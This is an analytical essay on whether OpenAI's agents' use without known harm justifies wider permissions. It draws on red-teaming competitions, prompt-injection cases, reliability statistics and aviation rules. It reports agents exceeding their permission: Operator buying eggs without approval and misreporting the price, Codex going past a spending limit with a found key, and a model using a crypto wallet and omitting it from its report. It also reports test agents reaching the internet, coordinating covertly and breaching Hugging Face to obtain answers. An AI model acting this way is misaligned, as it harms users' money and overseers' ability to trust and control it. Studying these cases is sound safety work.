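These cases show that particular attacks worked, but give little idea of how many others would. A public competition in March and April 2025 gives a better idea. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents running on 22 leading models to break their rules. The UK AISI, OpenAI and other developers sponsored the competition, which had $171,800 in prizes. The agents worked in 44 invented scenarios with simulated tools, so nobody could get hurt. In one scenario, participants had to get a shopping agent to buy a gun for a user despite having information that the user was 14.

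More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about one in 29. Every model failed repeatedly on every type of forbidden behaviour. Because a participant could try several times in one conversation, the organisers also counted by session, and found that 12.7 percent of sessions ended in a violation. The figure was 27.1 percent for attacks hidden in outside content and 5.7 percent for direct attacks.

The organisers then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that had not taken part. With one attack per forbidden behaviour, the models broke their rules on 20 to 60 percent of the behaviours. With ten, most models failed on nearly all of them. These attacks had already worked, so the rates are far higher than an ordinary attacker would achieve at first, but anyone who obtained the collection could have started with these attacks.

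Attacks that worked on the more robust models also tended to work on less robust ones, and models from the same developer, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, shared weaknesses. More capable models were not reliably safer.

In the later competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 8,648 of 272,000 attacks on 13 models succeeded. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that attacks carried over from more robust models to weaker ones but not the other way round. For example, Dziemian and colleagues released 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, an openly available Chinese model, and none worked on any of the closed models. A developer with a robust model can thus ignore many attacks on weaker competitors, but attacks that work on its flagship can also work on its own cheaper models.

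Failures in different products are not independent. LayerX's game worked against six browsers from six companies. A year without observed harm in any of them is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than it would be if each needed its own attack. It may mean only that nobody had yet used an attack that works on all six.

### Fixes and new permissions

If releasing an agent in steps is meant to make the next step safer, developers should fix the flaws testers find before giving the agent its next permission. The table compares each of the main attacks with whichever of OpenAI's nine releases came next.

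| Attack | OpenAI learned of it | Success rate | Fixed | Next release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehberger on Operator | About three weeks before he published in February 2025 | Not measured | About two weeks after his report | Computer use in the API, March 2025: after the fix |
| Radware on Deep Research | 18 June 2025 | 50% (OpenAI), 100% (Radware) | Early August 2025 | ChatGPT agent, July 2025: before the fix |
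| CAISI on ChatGPT agent | July 2025, from CAISI | About 50% | Within one business day | Instant Checkout, September 2025: after the fix |
| LayerX on Atlas | 30 October 2025 | Not published | By June 2026 | ChatGPT Work, July 2026: after the fix |
| Zenity on Atlas | 11 January 2026 | Not published | Still open in August 2026 | ChatGPT Work, July 2026: before any fix |
| Zenity on Workspace Agents | 4 June 2026 | Not published | 8 June 2026 | ChatGPT Work, July 2026: after the fix |

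OpenAI fixed four of the six before it next widened its agents' permissions. But in the summer of 2025, it gave ChatGPT agent a terminal and access to connected accounts while an attack that exploited Deep Research's access to Gmail still worked. Nobody has shown that the same email worked on ChatGPT agent, but Radware thought the method would work with other connectors. OpenAI did not tell Radware when it fixed the flaw, and acknowledged it only in September.

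OpenAI fixed some kinds of flaw much faster than others. It took days to repair the software flaws behind the attacks by CAISI and on Workspace Agents, but about seven weeks to stop Radware's email attack, which used persuasive text to manipulate the model. It acknowledged "meaningful risks" from Zenity's attacks on Atlas after five weeks and had issued no patch by August. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* explains that no easy patch exists because the attacks use the browser's intended functions of reading web content and acting on the user's accounts. OpenAI has been widening permissions of this kind.

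Some of OpenAI's fixes addressed more than a single attack. By March 2026 it had added a safeguard called Safe Url, which checks whether the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in a conversation. If so, the product either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the transfer. This addresses many data thefts, including ones where the model has been fooled. It would not obviously stop a diverted agent from messaging the user's contacts or ordering a tablet.

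### How much a demonstrated attack weighs

A demonstrated attack proves that a weakness exists, but not how often anyone will exploit it. In a demonstration, the researcher plants the hostile message, acts as the user and makes a request that suits the attack. A criminal has to reach a real person who has connected the right account and happens to ask for the right thing, and has to gain enough to justify the effort. Damage to one real customer would be evidence about all of these steps, so it should weigh more than a demonstration with the same effects.

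The two kinds of evidence can be combined to estimate the expected number of successful attacks, which is N × a × p. Here N is the number of suitable requests users make, a is the share made while a working hostile message is waiting, and p is the probability that the attack succeeds. Radware and OpenAI measured only p, and even OpenAI's lower figure was 0.5. At that rate, if users had asked Deep Research about their mail a million times before the fix, and such an email had been waiting for one request in 10,000, about 50 thefts would have followed.

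Radware saw no evidence that attackers had exploited the flaw, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025). Thefts may have happened without anyone noticing. If there were none, hardly anyone can have tried, because the agent resisted only half the time. The absence of observed thefts in the summer of 2025 is therefore almost no evidence that it was safe to let an agent both read email and browse the web.

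Defenders of staged release can accept this and still think the policy worked. On their view, friendly researchers should find the flaws before criminals take an interest, and OpenAI says it wants to discover and patch attacks "before they’re weaponized in the wild". CAISI found its attack chain through continued testing of a released product. Some of the researchers also had help that criminals would lack, such as early access. OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses.

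Critics can point to how regularly new attacks appear. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that broke AI agents in ten days in July 2026, though not all of the agents were OpenAI's. Radware reported a second attack within months of the first fix, and Rehberger had expected more ways around Operator's defences. If researchers can nearly always find another working attack, fixing the known ones does not explain why so little harm to users has come to light. The explanation would have to be that few criminals are looking for attacks, and that could change faster than OpenAI can retrain a model. GPT-Red's success against older models suggests that automated search could speed up that change.

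Security firms have commercial reasons to make their findings look alarming. LayerX advertised its protection for the Atlas browser the day after the browser came out, and called itself the first browser security company to support it (LayerX, 2025). Radware's report ends with an invitation to try its product for protecting agents. *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026), a Zenity press release, says that any organisation using Workspace Agents was exposed, but Zenity's technical report adds that the victim had to be logged in, have a service already connected and click the link. Firms also seldom publish failed attacks, so the number of successful ones can't show how secure an agent is. OpenAI has an incentive to make the attacks look less serious, and the two sides' figures for the same email differ by a factor of two.

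OpenAI confirmed Radware's and CAISI's attacks in its own tests or statements, and CAISI sells nothing, so the commercial motive is a weak reason to doubt that the attacks work. It is a better reason to doubt the general impression that agents are as easy to break as ever. Rehberger quickly found a basic version of his attack on Operator. Radware's first attempts on Deep Research all failed, and Zenity had to get past several separate defences in Atlas. These are only three accounts of different products, but they suggest that working attacks now take more work to find.

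The growing difficulty of finding attacks helps users only while each attacker has to find their own. Once somebody has published or sold a working attack, others can copy it with almost no effort until OpenAI fixes the vulnerability. How long known attacks keep working therefore matters as much as how hard they are to find. For OpenAI, that time has ranged from one business day to more than six months.

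## What heavy use without known harm can prove

Outside testers have shown many times that OpenAI's agents can fail. The agents' defenders can reply that people have used them for nearly two years with very little known harm. Some harm may go unreported, but if we assume for now that somebody notices every case, a clean record means that nothing harmful happened. That record is stronger evidence about the next million tasks the more tasks it covers and the more closely they resemble the new ones.

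### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that a single task causes harm. If p is the same for every task and the tasks are independent, the chance that n tasks in a row cause no harm is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Even a fairly dangerous agent can have a clean record by luck. A common way to allow for this is to find the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5 percent of the time, and to treat anything higher as implausible. This means solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np ≈ 3 and

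p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if an event has not occurred in n cases, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on its risk is about 3/n. The approximation works for samples of more than about 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) as a caution against reading too much into a complication rate of zero. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a disaster can say with 95 percent confidence only that the risk is below about 1 percent.

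An agent that has completed 10,000 tasks without harm could still cause harm in 0.03 percent of tasks. At that rate, it would cause 3,000 harms over ten million tasks. The 0.03 percent is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower.

The rule can also overstate risk, especially when someone combines several risks, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Suppose an analyst looks for ten kinds of harm in 10,000 tasks, finds none, and adds up the ten limits of 0.03 percent to get 0.3 percent. That total is ten times too high. None of the tasks involved any of the ten harms, so the limit for all ten combined is still 0.03 percent.

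Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approached the problem from the observer's beliefs. Someone who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for a time t₀ without failing should put the chance of a further time t without failure at

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

So the program has an even chance of running without failure for as long again. If we count tasks instead of hours, an agent that has completed 10,000 tasks without harm has an even chance of completing the next 10,000 without harm, and about one chance in a thousand of doing so for the next ten million.

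Observers usually know more about a system than its record of use, and this can justify more confidence, but only if the extra knowledge is very strong. If a program must typically run for a million hours before failing, and its developers can test it for only a thousand, Littlewood and Strigini calculate that the developers essentially have to believe the program meets that requirement before they start testing. The mistakes that OpenAI's Operator made in testing gave no such grounds for confidence, and OpenAI cautioned that even a perfect test score would not guarantee the same performance in real use.

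### Users, tasks and purchases

The rule of three requires n, the number of trials. The user numbers in OpenAI's payment announcements cover ChatGPT as a whole, not just its use for payments. So does the figure in Bloomberg's *PayPal Reaches Deal to Put Digital Wallet Into OpenAI’s ChatGPT* (2025), which reports a statement that hundreds of millions of people use OpenAI's AI to find products.

Those figures barely narrow down the number of agent purchases. Suppose one in 1,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users made one purchase through an agent each month. A year without known harm would cover 14.4 million purchases and put the rate of harm below about one in 4.8 million. If only one in 100,000 did so, the year would cover 144,000 purchases, and the limit would be about one in 48,000.

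Operator's system card came out with the product, before there was public use to count. A useful denominator would be the number of completed tasks for each agent and model. It would also help to know how many involved paying, sending messages or reading private data, and how many ran without anyone watching. Even if all 5,000 staff requests that OpenAI replayed in testing dots had originally gone well, the limit would be 0.06 percent.

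Even an accurate count of tasks can exaggerate the evidence. If 100 people each have an agent reorder the same groceries 100 times, the record contains 10,000 tasks but may be worth little more than 100 independent ones. The upper limit on the rate of harm would then be closer to 3 percent than to 0.03 percent. A million purchases from a handful of large, well-run shops would also be weak evidence that an agent can recognise a dishonest shop.

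### Tasks that meet no attacker

A long, clean record of purchases is good evidence that an agent rarely makes ordinary mistakes, such as ordering the wrong size of shoes, because it could make one on any order. But a prompt injection can succeed only if the agent reads one. If the agent has never read a product review containing one, its record doesn't show that it would ignore the injection.

Suppose agents complete ten million tasks without harm. If one task in 100 included an attack, the agents resisted about 100,000 attacks, which would be excellent evidence that the success rate per attack is low, probably below 0.003 percent. If one task in 10,000 included an attack, they resisted about 1,000, and the limit rises to 0.3 percent. If one task in a million did, they resisted only about ten. The rule of three does not work for so few cases, but solving the original equation gives a limit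 of 26 percent. The agents could therefore be about as easy to fool as Operator's model was in OpenAI's test and still complete ten million tasks without harm.

Now suppose that attackers take an interest and the share of tasks with an attack rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. The next ten million tasks would include 1,000 attacks. If the agents were no more vulnerable than before and still obeyed a quarter of the attacks, they would cause 250 harms.

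Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability always depends on the environment it runs in. The same operating system, for example, can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They add that nobody knew how to measure the stress an environment puts on software well enough to use its reliability in one environment to predict its reliability in another. For agents, counting the hostile messages they read would be a start, but criminals' methods may also improve, which the count wouldn't show.

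### Mild harms and severe ones

The rarer a harm has to be, the more clean tasks it takes to show that it is rare enough. With the rule of three, the number of tasks needed is 3 divided by the highest acceptable rate. The acceptable rates in this table are illustrative.

| Harm | Highest acceptable rate | Clean tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong shoes, which the buyer can return | 1 in 100 | 300 |
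| Private email sent to the wrong colleague | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| A month's rent paid to a stranger | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| Life savings sent to a thief | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

The developers of self-driving cars faced the same problem. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to prove themselves as safe as human drivers. The US then had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show that their rate was no higher, self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. At the time of the study, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles.

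Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so a few million failure-free miles would be enough to assess them. The same driving record could thus give a developer convincing evidence about minor crashes and almost none about deaths. OpenAI could be in a similar position if its agents' record was long enough to rule out frequent wrong orders but far too short to rule out occasional ruinous transfers.

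Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot simply "drive their way to safety" before release and need other kinds of evidence. They also expected some uncertainty to remain and thought regulation should adapt as the technology does. This partly supports iterative deployment, because only wide use can supply hundreds of millions of trials. But people bear the risk while the evidence accumulates, and a company that releases a product to gather evidence cannot also claim that the evidence already exists.

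The gap is even wider in aviation software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that may fail on at most one ten-hour flight in a billion. Testing would have to run for about ten billion hours before a failure could be expected, which would take 114 years even with 10,000 copies running at once.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that act rarely in real use but that testers can run quickly. In one of their examples, testing a system that handles one input per day would take 1.32 years if each test took a tenth of a second, rather than more than a million years. The exception applies quite well to shopping agents. A household may buy shoes twice a year, but a developer can have thousands of agents buy shoes in mock shops in an afternoon.

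Such tests do not remove all doubt. Looking back on their paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt then becomes whether the test set-up and the method of marking the results can be trusted. A million purchases in mock shops prove little if the mock shops lack the tricks of real ones. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the idea of a fixed limit on how much reliability anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

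Another way to compensate for a short record is to limit the damage a failure can do. A record of 10,000 purchases without a loss is still compatible with a loss rate of 0.03 percent. If each purchase is capped at $120, that rate would cost an average of at most 3.6 cents per purchase. For transfers of $100,000, the same rate would cost an average of $30 per transfer, and each actual loss could ruin someone. The British nuclear industry has long used this approach. Its guidelines in the early 1990s did not let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed better protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms.

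Staged release also tends to find common failures before rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failures from the testing of a military-style command and control system, whose developers corrected faults as they appeared. After 40 failures, the average time to the next one was 289 units, and testing had lasted 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the average had risen to 1,054 units, but testing had lasted 70 times that long. Removing the frequent faults early helps a lot, but those that remain are harder to find. In some large systems studied elsewhere, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

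If OpenAI corrects whatever goes wrong in early use, harm should soon become less frequent, which benefits users. But correcting common mistakes does not show that the agent is free of rare, serious ones.

### When a record carries over to a wider permission

Use without known harm under a narrow permission supports granting a wider one only if the same failures would have the same effects under both. This is sometimes true, as when OpenAI extended Wallet from Pro to Plus subscribers. The new users got the same approval screen and the same kind of payment token. They may attract different scams or shop in different places, but a wrong order would do about as much damage as before.

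A clean record is much weaker evidence for widening an agent's permissions when the change removes a safeguard, because the record depends on the safeguard as well as the agent. Suppose an agent proposes a bad purchase once in 1,000 times, and buyers reject 99 percent of those on the approval screen. One purchase in 100,000 then causes harm, so a run of 10,000 purchases has about a 90 percent chance of being clean. If OpenAI lets the same agent buy without approval, 10,000 purchases will include about ten bad ones.

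OpenAI could still learn a lot from those 10,000 purchases by counting the ones that buyers rejected or corrected. The rule of three applies only when there are no events, but similar limits exist for other counts. For instance, five wrong proposals in 10,000 purchases would put the agent's own error rate below about 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. This figure is a far better guide to unsupervised buying than the absence of harm is, if buyers were paying attention and rejected the purchases because they were wrong.

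A wider permission can also let the agent act in unfamiliar settings. Instant Checkout worked only with participating shops, but Visa's agreement with OpenAI would in principle let agents pay at more than 175 million merchant locations, according to The Next Web. These could include shops that nobody at OpenAI had looked at, so a clean record with the participating shops is weak evidence about fraud at the rest.

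Changing the model also weakens the evidence from its past use. Littlewood and Strigini note that trying to correct one fault can introduce another, and that there is no limit to how much worse this could make the software. They saw no way to become confident in a correction except to run the new version for a long time. OpenAI has often replaced or retrained the models behind its agents, and the evidence that the new ones are safer comes mostly from tests, not from the old models' record.

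A company might argue instead from its history of releases. Littlewood and Strigini considered a method that has succeeded in all n of its past uses. If each use has the same unknown chance of success, and the observer starts with no knowledge of that chance, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight of the nine OpenAI releases described earlier widened a permission. Even if all eight had been perfectly safe, the formula would give a 10 percent chance that the next one would not be. It also assumes that every step carries the same risk, which is a generous assumption when one step lets an agent pass an order to a shop on Etsy and another lets an agent work unattended across a user's accounts.

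### How twin-engine aircraft earned longer routes

For decades, good records in aviation have led to wider permissions. An aircraft with two engines can fly on one if the other fails, but it then has to reach an airport before the second engine fails. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore limits how far from an airport such aircraft may fly. From 1953, the limit was 60 minutes of flying time on one engine. The FAA allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988, and in 2007 it made still longer limits possible. The rules are called ETOPS, for "extended operations".

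Aircraft have to meet a stricter standard for each increase. The standard is based on how often engines shut down in flight, averaged over twelve months across all aircraft worldwide with the same airframe and engine combination. *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, lists the current thresholds.

| Longest flight to an airport on one engine | Highest rate of engine shutdowns |
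|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours |
| More than 180 minutes | 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours |

A manufacturer that relies on its record normally needs at least 250,000 engine-hours. It must report the circumstances and cause of every shutdown, and it generally has to correct the causes if the rate is above the target. At a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, 250,000 hours would include about five. If there were none, the rule of three would put the rate below 0.012, which is low enough for the 180-minute standard but not quite for the standard for longer flights. The number of hours required therefore rises roughly in proportion to the strength of the claim.

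These thresholds count engine shutdowns, which are warnings that usually harm nobody because the other engine keeps the aircraft flying. Shutdowns are far more common than crashes, so regulators can measure their rate in a reasonable time and calculate the risk on a longer route. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, an engine has a chance of about 6 in 100,000 of failing during a three-hour diversion. On a ten-hour flight with two engines, the chance that one fails is about one in 2,500. If the failures are independent, both engines fail on about one flight in 42 million, even if every diversion takes the full three hours.

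That result depends heavily on the two engines failing independently. If one shutdown in 100 had a cause that also stopped the other engine, such as a repair botched on both, the aircraft would lose both engines on one flight in 250,000. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) therefore restricts maintenance on the same critical system of both engines during one visit. An airline whose shutdown rate rises above a set level must also look for common causes across its operations.

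Regulators always required more than good engine records. FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) describes the approach as "preclude and protect", which means preventing diversions and making sure passengers survive any that still happen. Airlines need enough fuel for the worst case, airports that can receive the aircraft, and crews who know what to do. An airline normally had to fly under the 120-minute limit for a year before applying for 180 minutes.

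According to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), ETOPS flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while the engine shutdown rate fell to less than half its 1980s level. The agency monitors the rate after approval and can withdraw a permission if the rate becomes too high.

The FAA has also rejected an argument based on a clean record. When it proposed to extend some of the rules to aircraft with three or four engines, their operators objected that 35 years of experience showed the rules were unnecessary. The FAA replied that the flights had changed. Aircraft now crossed more remote and colder regions, and the US military had abandoned airports on Adak and Wake Islands that pilots had relied on in emergencies. The agency did give the record some weight and left these aircraft exempt from the stricter engine maintenance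 rules and most of the other rules on flights within 180 minutes of an airport.

For the Boeing 777, the FAA introduced another way to qualify, which replaces much of the service experience with demanding tests and proof that the manufacturer has eliminated the flaws of earlier designs. OpenAI does something similar when it offers test results for a new agent. However, the FAA requires the manufacturer to keep reporting and resolving problems for at least the first 250,000 engine-hours after such an approval.

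### What agents share with aircraft engines

OpenAI's agents could generate exposure much faster than aircraft do. Even 100,000 purchases a day would be more than 36 million a year. OpenAI can also widen permissions in small steps, such as raising a spending limit from $20 to $50 and then to $120. The agents also produce countable warnings. A purchase that the buyer rejects is the nearest equivalent of an engine shutdown, because the agent has failed but the safeguard has prevented the damage. Another warning is an email addressed to the wrong person that the user corrects before sending.

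The Code of Federal Regulations, however, requires the manufacturers to give the FAA monthly figures on shutdowns, flight hours and the number of flights, so the regulator gets both the failures and the exposure. OpenAI has no comparable duty to report how many purchases its agents make and how many of those users reject. It could publish these numbers voluntarily, but unless it does, outsiders cannot calculate the rejection rate.

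Agents' failures are also less independent than those of well-maintained engines. All agents that run on one model share its weaknesses, so an instruction that fools one may fool many. The same instruction may also fool the model that checks the agent. The user's approval is a more independent safeguard because people and models tend to make different mistakes, but delegated purchases would remove it.

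The largest difference is that nobody is trying to make the engines fail. Metal fatigue is no more likely to cause a shutdown when an aircraft is far from an airport, so last year's shutdown rate is a fair guide to next year's. An attacker can wait until agents are allowed to spend more, then send the same message to thousands of them in a day. A threshold based on a twelve-month average would work reasonably well for errors such as wrong sizes and mistyped addresses, but the average theft rate might still meet the threshold the morning after the first large attack.

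## How harm by agents comes to light

Premise 3 of the argument is that somebody would have noticed any harm. If that is false, a clean record does not support a wider permission. Harm by an agent usually becomes public in five steps. The user notices that something went wrong, traces it to the agent and reports it. The company then confirms the report, and somebody publishes it. If any of these steps fails, outsiders cannot tell that the harm occurred.

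### A dozen eggs for $31.43

All five steps worked in February 2025, soon after OpenAI released Operator. Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, describes the case in *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025). Fowler asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery, signed it in to grocery services that had credit cards on file, and walked away. A few minutes later, a card app alerted Fowler to a purchase on Instacart. Operator had bought eggs for $13.19, and the total came to $31.43 with delivery, fees and a tip. It never asked for approval, and it reported the total as $19.68.

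OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. This appears to be the only time OpenAI has publicly confirmed that one of its consumer agents lost a user money.

The loss was small, and the victim was unusually well placed to notice and publicize it. The journalist was testing the agent, had card alerts switched on, could get an answer from OpenAI and had a newspaper to publish the story. Most people would probably have complained privately and kept the eggs. OpenAI also said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which suggests that it knew of other cases. Some may have come from its own tests, in which Operator skipped about one confirmation in twelve, but any that involved real users have stayed private.

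### Where reports get lost

Whether a user notices a harm depends mostly on what kind it is. A wrong order is easier to spot than a leaked address, and users may never learn that an agent overlooked a cheaper pair of shoes.

Harm can be hard to trace, even for an expert. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes giving a large job to ten sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in July 2026. When one session reached the developer's subscription limit, it wrote programs that continued the work through a separately billed service, using a key it found in its working folder. This cost about $453 in one day. Codex's request log didn't record these calls because the new programs had made them, and the developer found the charges on the billing page. The month's bill came to $812.47, although the account had a $600 monthly spending limit.

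When the developer reported what had happened, OpenAI first explained how such charges arise and asked for evidence, but a support specialist closed the case without compensation before the developer could send any. A second attempt, with full documentation, ended in automated messages. This is one user's account of a tool for programmers, and OpenAI has not publicly confirmed it. The developer also accepts some blame for leaving the key where the agent could read it. The case is publicly known only because of the forum post.

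Other reports become public but are never confirmed. According to Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent* (2026), a user claimed that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from the user's Gmail account without permission. OpenAI's logs could probably show whether this happened, but outsiders can't check them and so can neither count the claim as observed harm nor dismiss it.

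Even a confirmed harm may stay private, because a company can refund the user and fix the fault without disclosing the incident.

### How much silence is worth

Let q be the chance that a single harm becomes public. If each of the five steps succeeds 55 percent of the time, q is 0.55⁵, or about 5 percent. Now suppose ten harms have occurred, each with an independent 5 percent chance of becoming public. The chance that none does is

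(1 − 0.05)¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

So even after ten harms, there would be about a 60 percent chance of no reports. If there had been no harm, and nobody made a false report, there would certainly be no reports. An absence of reports is therefore only about 1.7 times (1/0.60) as likely with no harm as with ten harms. Someone who first thought the two equally likely should put the chance of no harm at about 63 percent after hearing of none.

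The result changes a great deal with q.

| Chance that each harm becomes public | Chance of silence after ten harms | Factor by which silence raises the odds of "no harm" over "ten harms" | Harms needed before silence has less than a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1,024 | 5 |
| 20% | 11% | 9.3 | 14 |
| 5% | 60% | 1.7 | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 1.1 | 299 |

Nobody has measured q for OpenAI's agents, and it must vary with the type of harm. If an agent sent someone's life savings to a thief, the victim would probably notice, complain publicly and contact a reporter. The absence of public reports is therefore fairly good evidence that this has not happened often. It is poor evidence about small losses, and almost no evidence about leaks that the victim cannot see.

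The harms may not come to light independently. One published case can prompt other users to check their own accounts, so that many cases surface together or none do. In the extreme case, where all ten harms become public or all ten stay hidden, there would be a 95 percent chance of no public reports, and their absence would be almost no evidence that the harms had not occurred.

### Attacks that hide themselves

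An attacker has good reason to keep q low. Users tend to read an agent's final answer and not the long record of steps behind it, so a theft can go unnoticed if the answer looks normal. The 2026 competition run by Dziemian and colleagues tested whether attackers could make an agent cause harm and still give a normal-looking answer.

In one of its 41 scenarios, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing message contains instructions to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. If the attack works, the summary looks complete and the user misses the deadline.

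The organisers used two checks to score attacks. A program tested whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model graded the agent's final answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including whether the answer concealed the attack. Every grade had to exceed 7 for the attack to pass. Thirty-two scenarios used both checks, seven used only the first and two used only the second. In most scenarios, therefore, an attack counted as a failure if the agent took the harmful action but its answer revealed the attack.

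The 464 participants succeeded in about 3 percent of their attacks. The rate ranged from 0.5 percent against Anthropic's Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5 models were among the more resistant. Attacks succeeded 4.8 percent of the time against agents that used tools such as email and shopping services, 3.1 percent against agents that operated a screen, and 2.5 percent against coding agents.

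The share of harmful actions that stayed hidden matters more for premise 3. When Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action, its final answer did not reveal it about 53 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for Opus 4.5. Models that were harder to fool did not consistently reveal the attack more often, so resisting an attack and revealing it seem to be partly separate abilities.

These figures don't measure how often real thefts go unnoticed. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers seldom have that information. Most of the models also ran with their reasoning switched off. But the competition shows that users can't rely on the final answer to notice an attack that the attacker is trying to hide.

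Agents have also left actions out of their reports without any attacker involved. On 26 June 2026, an internal OpenAI model was updating a cryptocurrency trading app and needed tokens to pay fees on a test network. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* that the model failed to get free tokens and then used a wallet without permission. The tokens were worth little. Ofonagoro (2026) notes in *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* that the model omitted the spending from its report. OpenAI discovered the case in September. If a shopping agent did the same, its user would have to find the charge on a card statement.

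### Who would find out

OpenAI is best placed to notice harm because it can read what its agents did. Besides the prompt injection monitor, it runs a system for developers, described in its *Misalignment monitoring*, that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions when the agent handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. The system can stop the conversation, but OpenAI warns that it can miss problems and may raise a flag only after an action is complete. It also does not cover requests made through Chat Completions, one of OpenAI's developer interfaces. A similar monitor on a consumer agent might catch a strange transfer of private data, but it would probably miss an order for the wrong shoes because the order would look ordinary.

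*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an OpenAI method that uses reasoning models to find misbehaviour from the way users respond. If an agent buys the wrong shoes and the buyer types "I never asked you to order those", the method could use that complaint to detect the mistake. But if the agent leaks the buyer's address and nobody notices, the conversation contains no complaint to find.

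Bug bounties reward outsiders who report flaws. OpenAI runs one and separately accepts reports of security incidents. Bounty reports describe attacks that the reporter has demonstrated, such as the one that earned Parameter Labs $5,000. They help prevent harm but seldom record harm that has already happened, because the people who look for flaws are rarely the people who lost money.

Public incident databases depend mostly on what others have already published. The AI Incident Database's entry on the egg purchase, *OpenAI's Operator Agent Reportedly Executed Unauthorized $31.43 Transaction Despite Safety Protocol*, rests on a single report, Fowler's column. The database groups similar cases under the first one reported, so one entry can cover several harms. Databases can also count one case twice. Two OECD entries, both with summaries written by AI, describe the same incident. *OpenAI AI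 Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024, and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates it to May 2023, but it began in May 2026.

Card disputes would catch many unwanted purchases, because buyers have a financial reason to complain. But the bank learns only that a customer rejects a charge, and may not learn that an agent made it. Fortune (2026) explains that a shop may recognise the company behind an agent without knowing which agent placed the order, so the shop, the agent's provider and the payment service may each hold an incomplete record. ChatGPT Wallet's record of each approval should help with this. It is unclear whether a bank would treat a purchase as unauthorised if the customer had given the agent access to the card. The complaints route described in OpenAI's *Unrecognized ChatGPT or API Credit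 Purchase Charges* covers only payments to OpenAI, not what an agent spends in a shop.

Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, but they need not report minor ones. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A large theft or a leak of medical records might qualify, but an unwanted $31 grocery order would not.

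California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has a higher threshold for reporting. Large developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The definition covers deaths and injuries from a model that its developer no longer controls, harm from catastrophic risks, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. It almost certainly would not cover an agent emptying one user's bank account. Both laws require developers to report only incidents they know about, and neither requires them to tell the public.

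### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks. The agents went looking for the answers instead of solving the tasks. The case is the best-documented example of how long harm by OpenAI's agents can take to come to light.

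According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in May, using an internal system meant for something else. By 26 May some had reached the internet when they were not supposed to, and around that time an internal team observed both behaviours. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test could continue.

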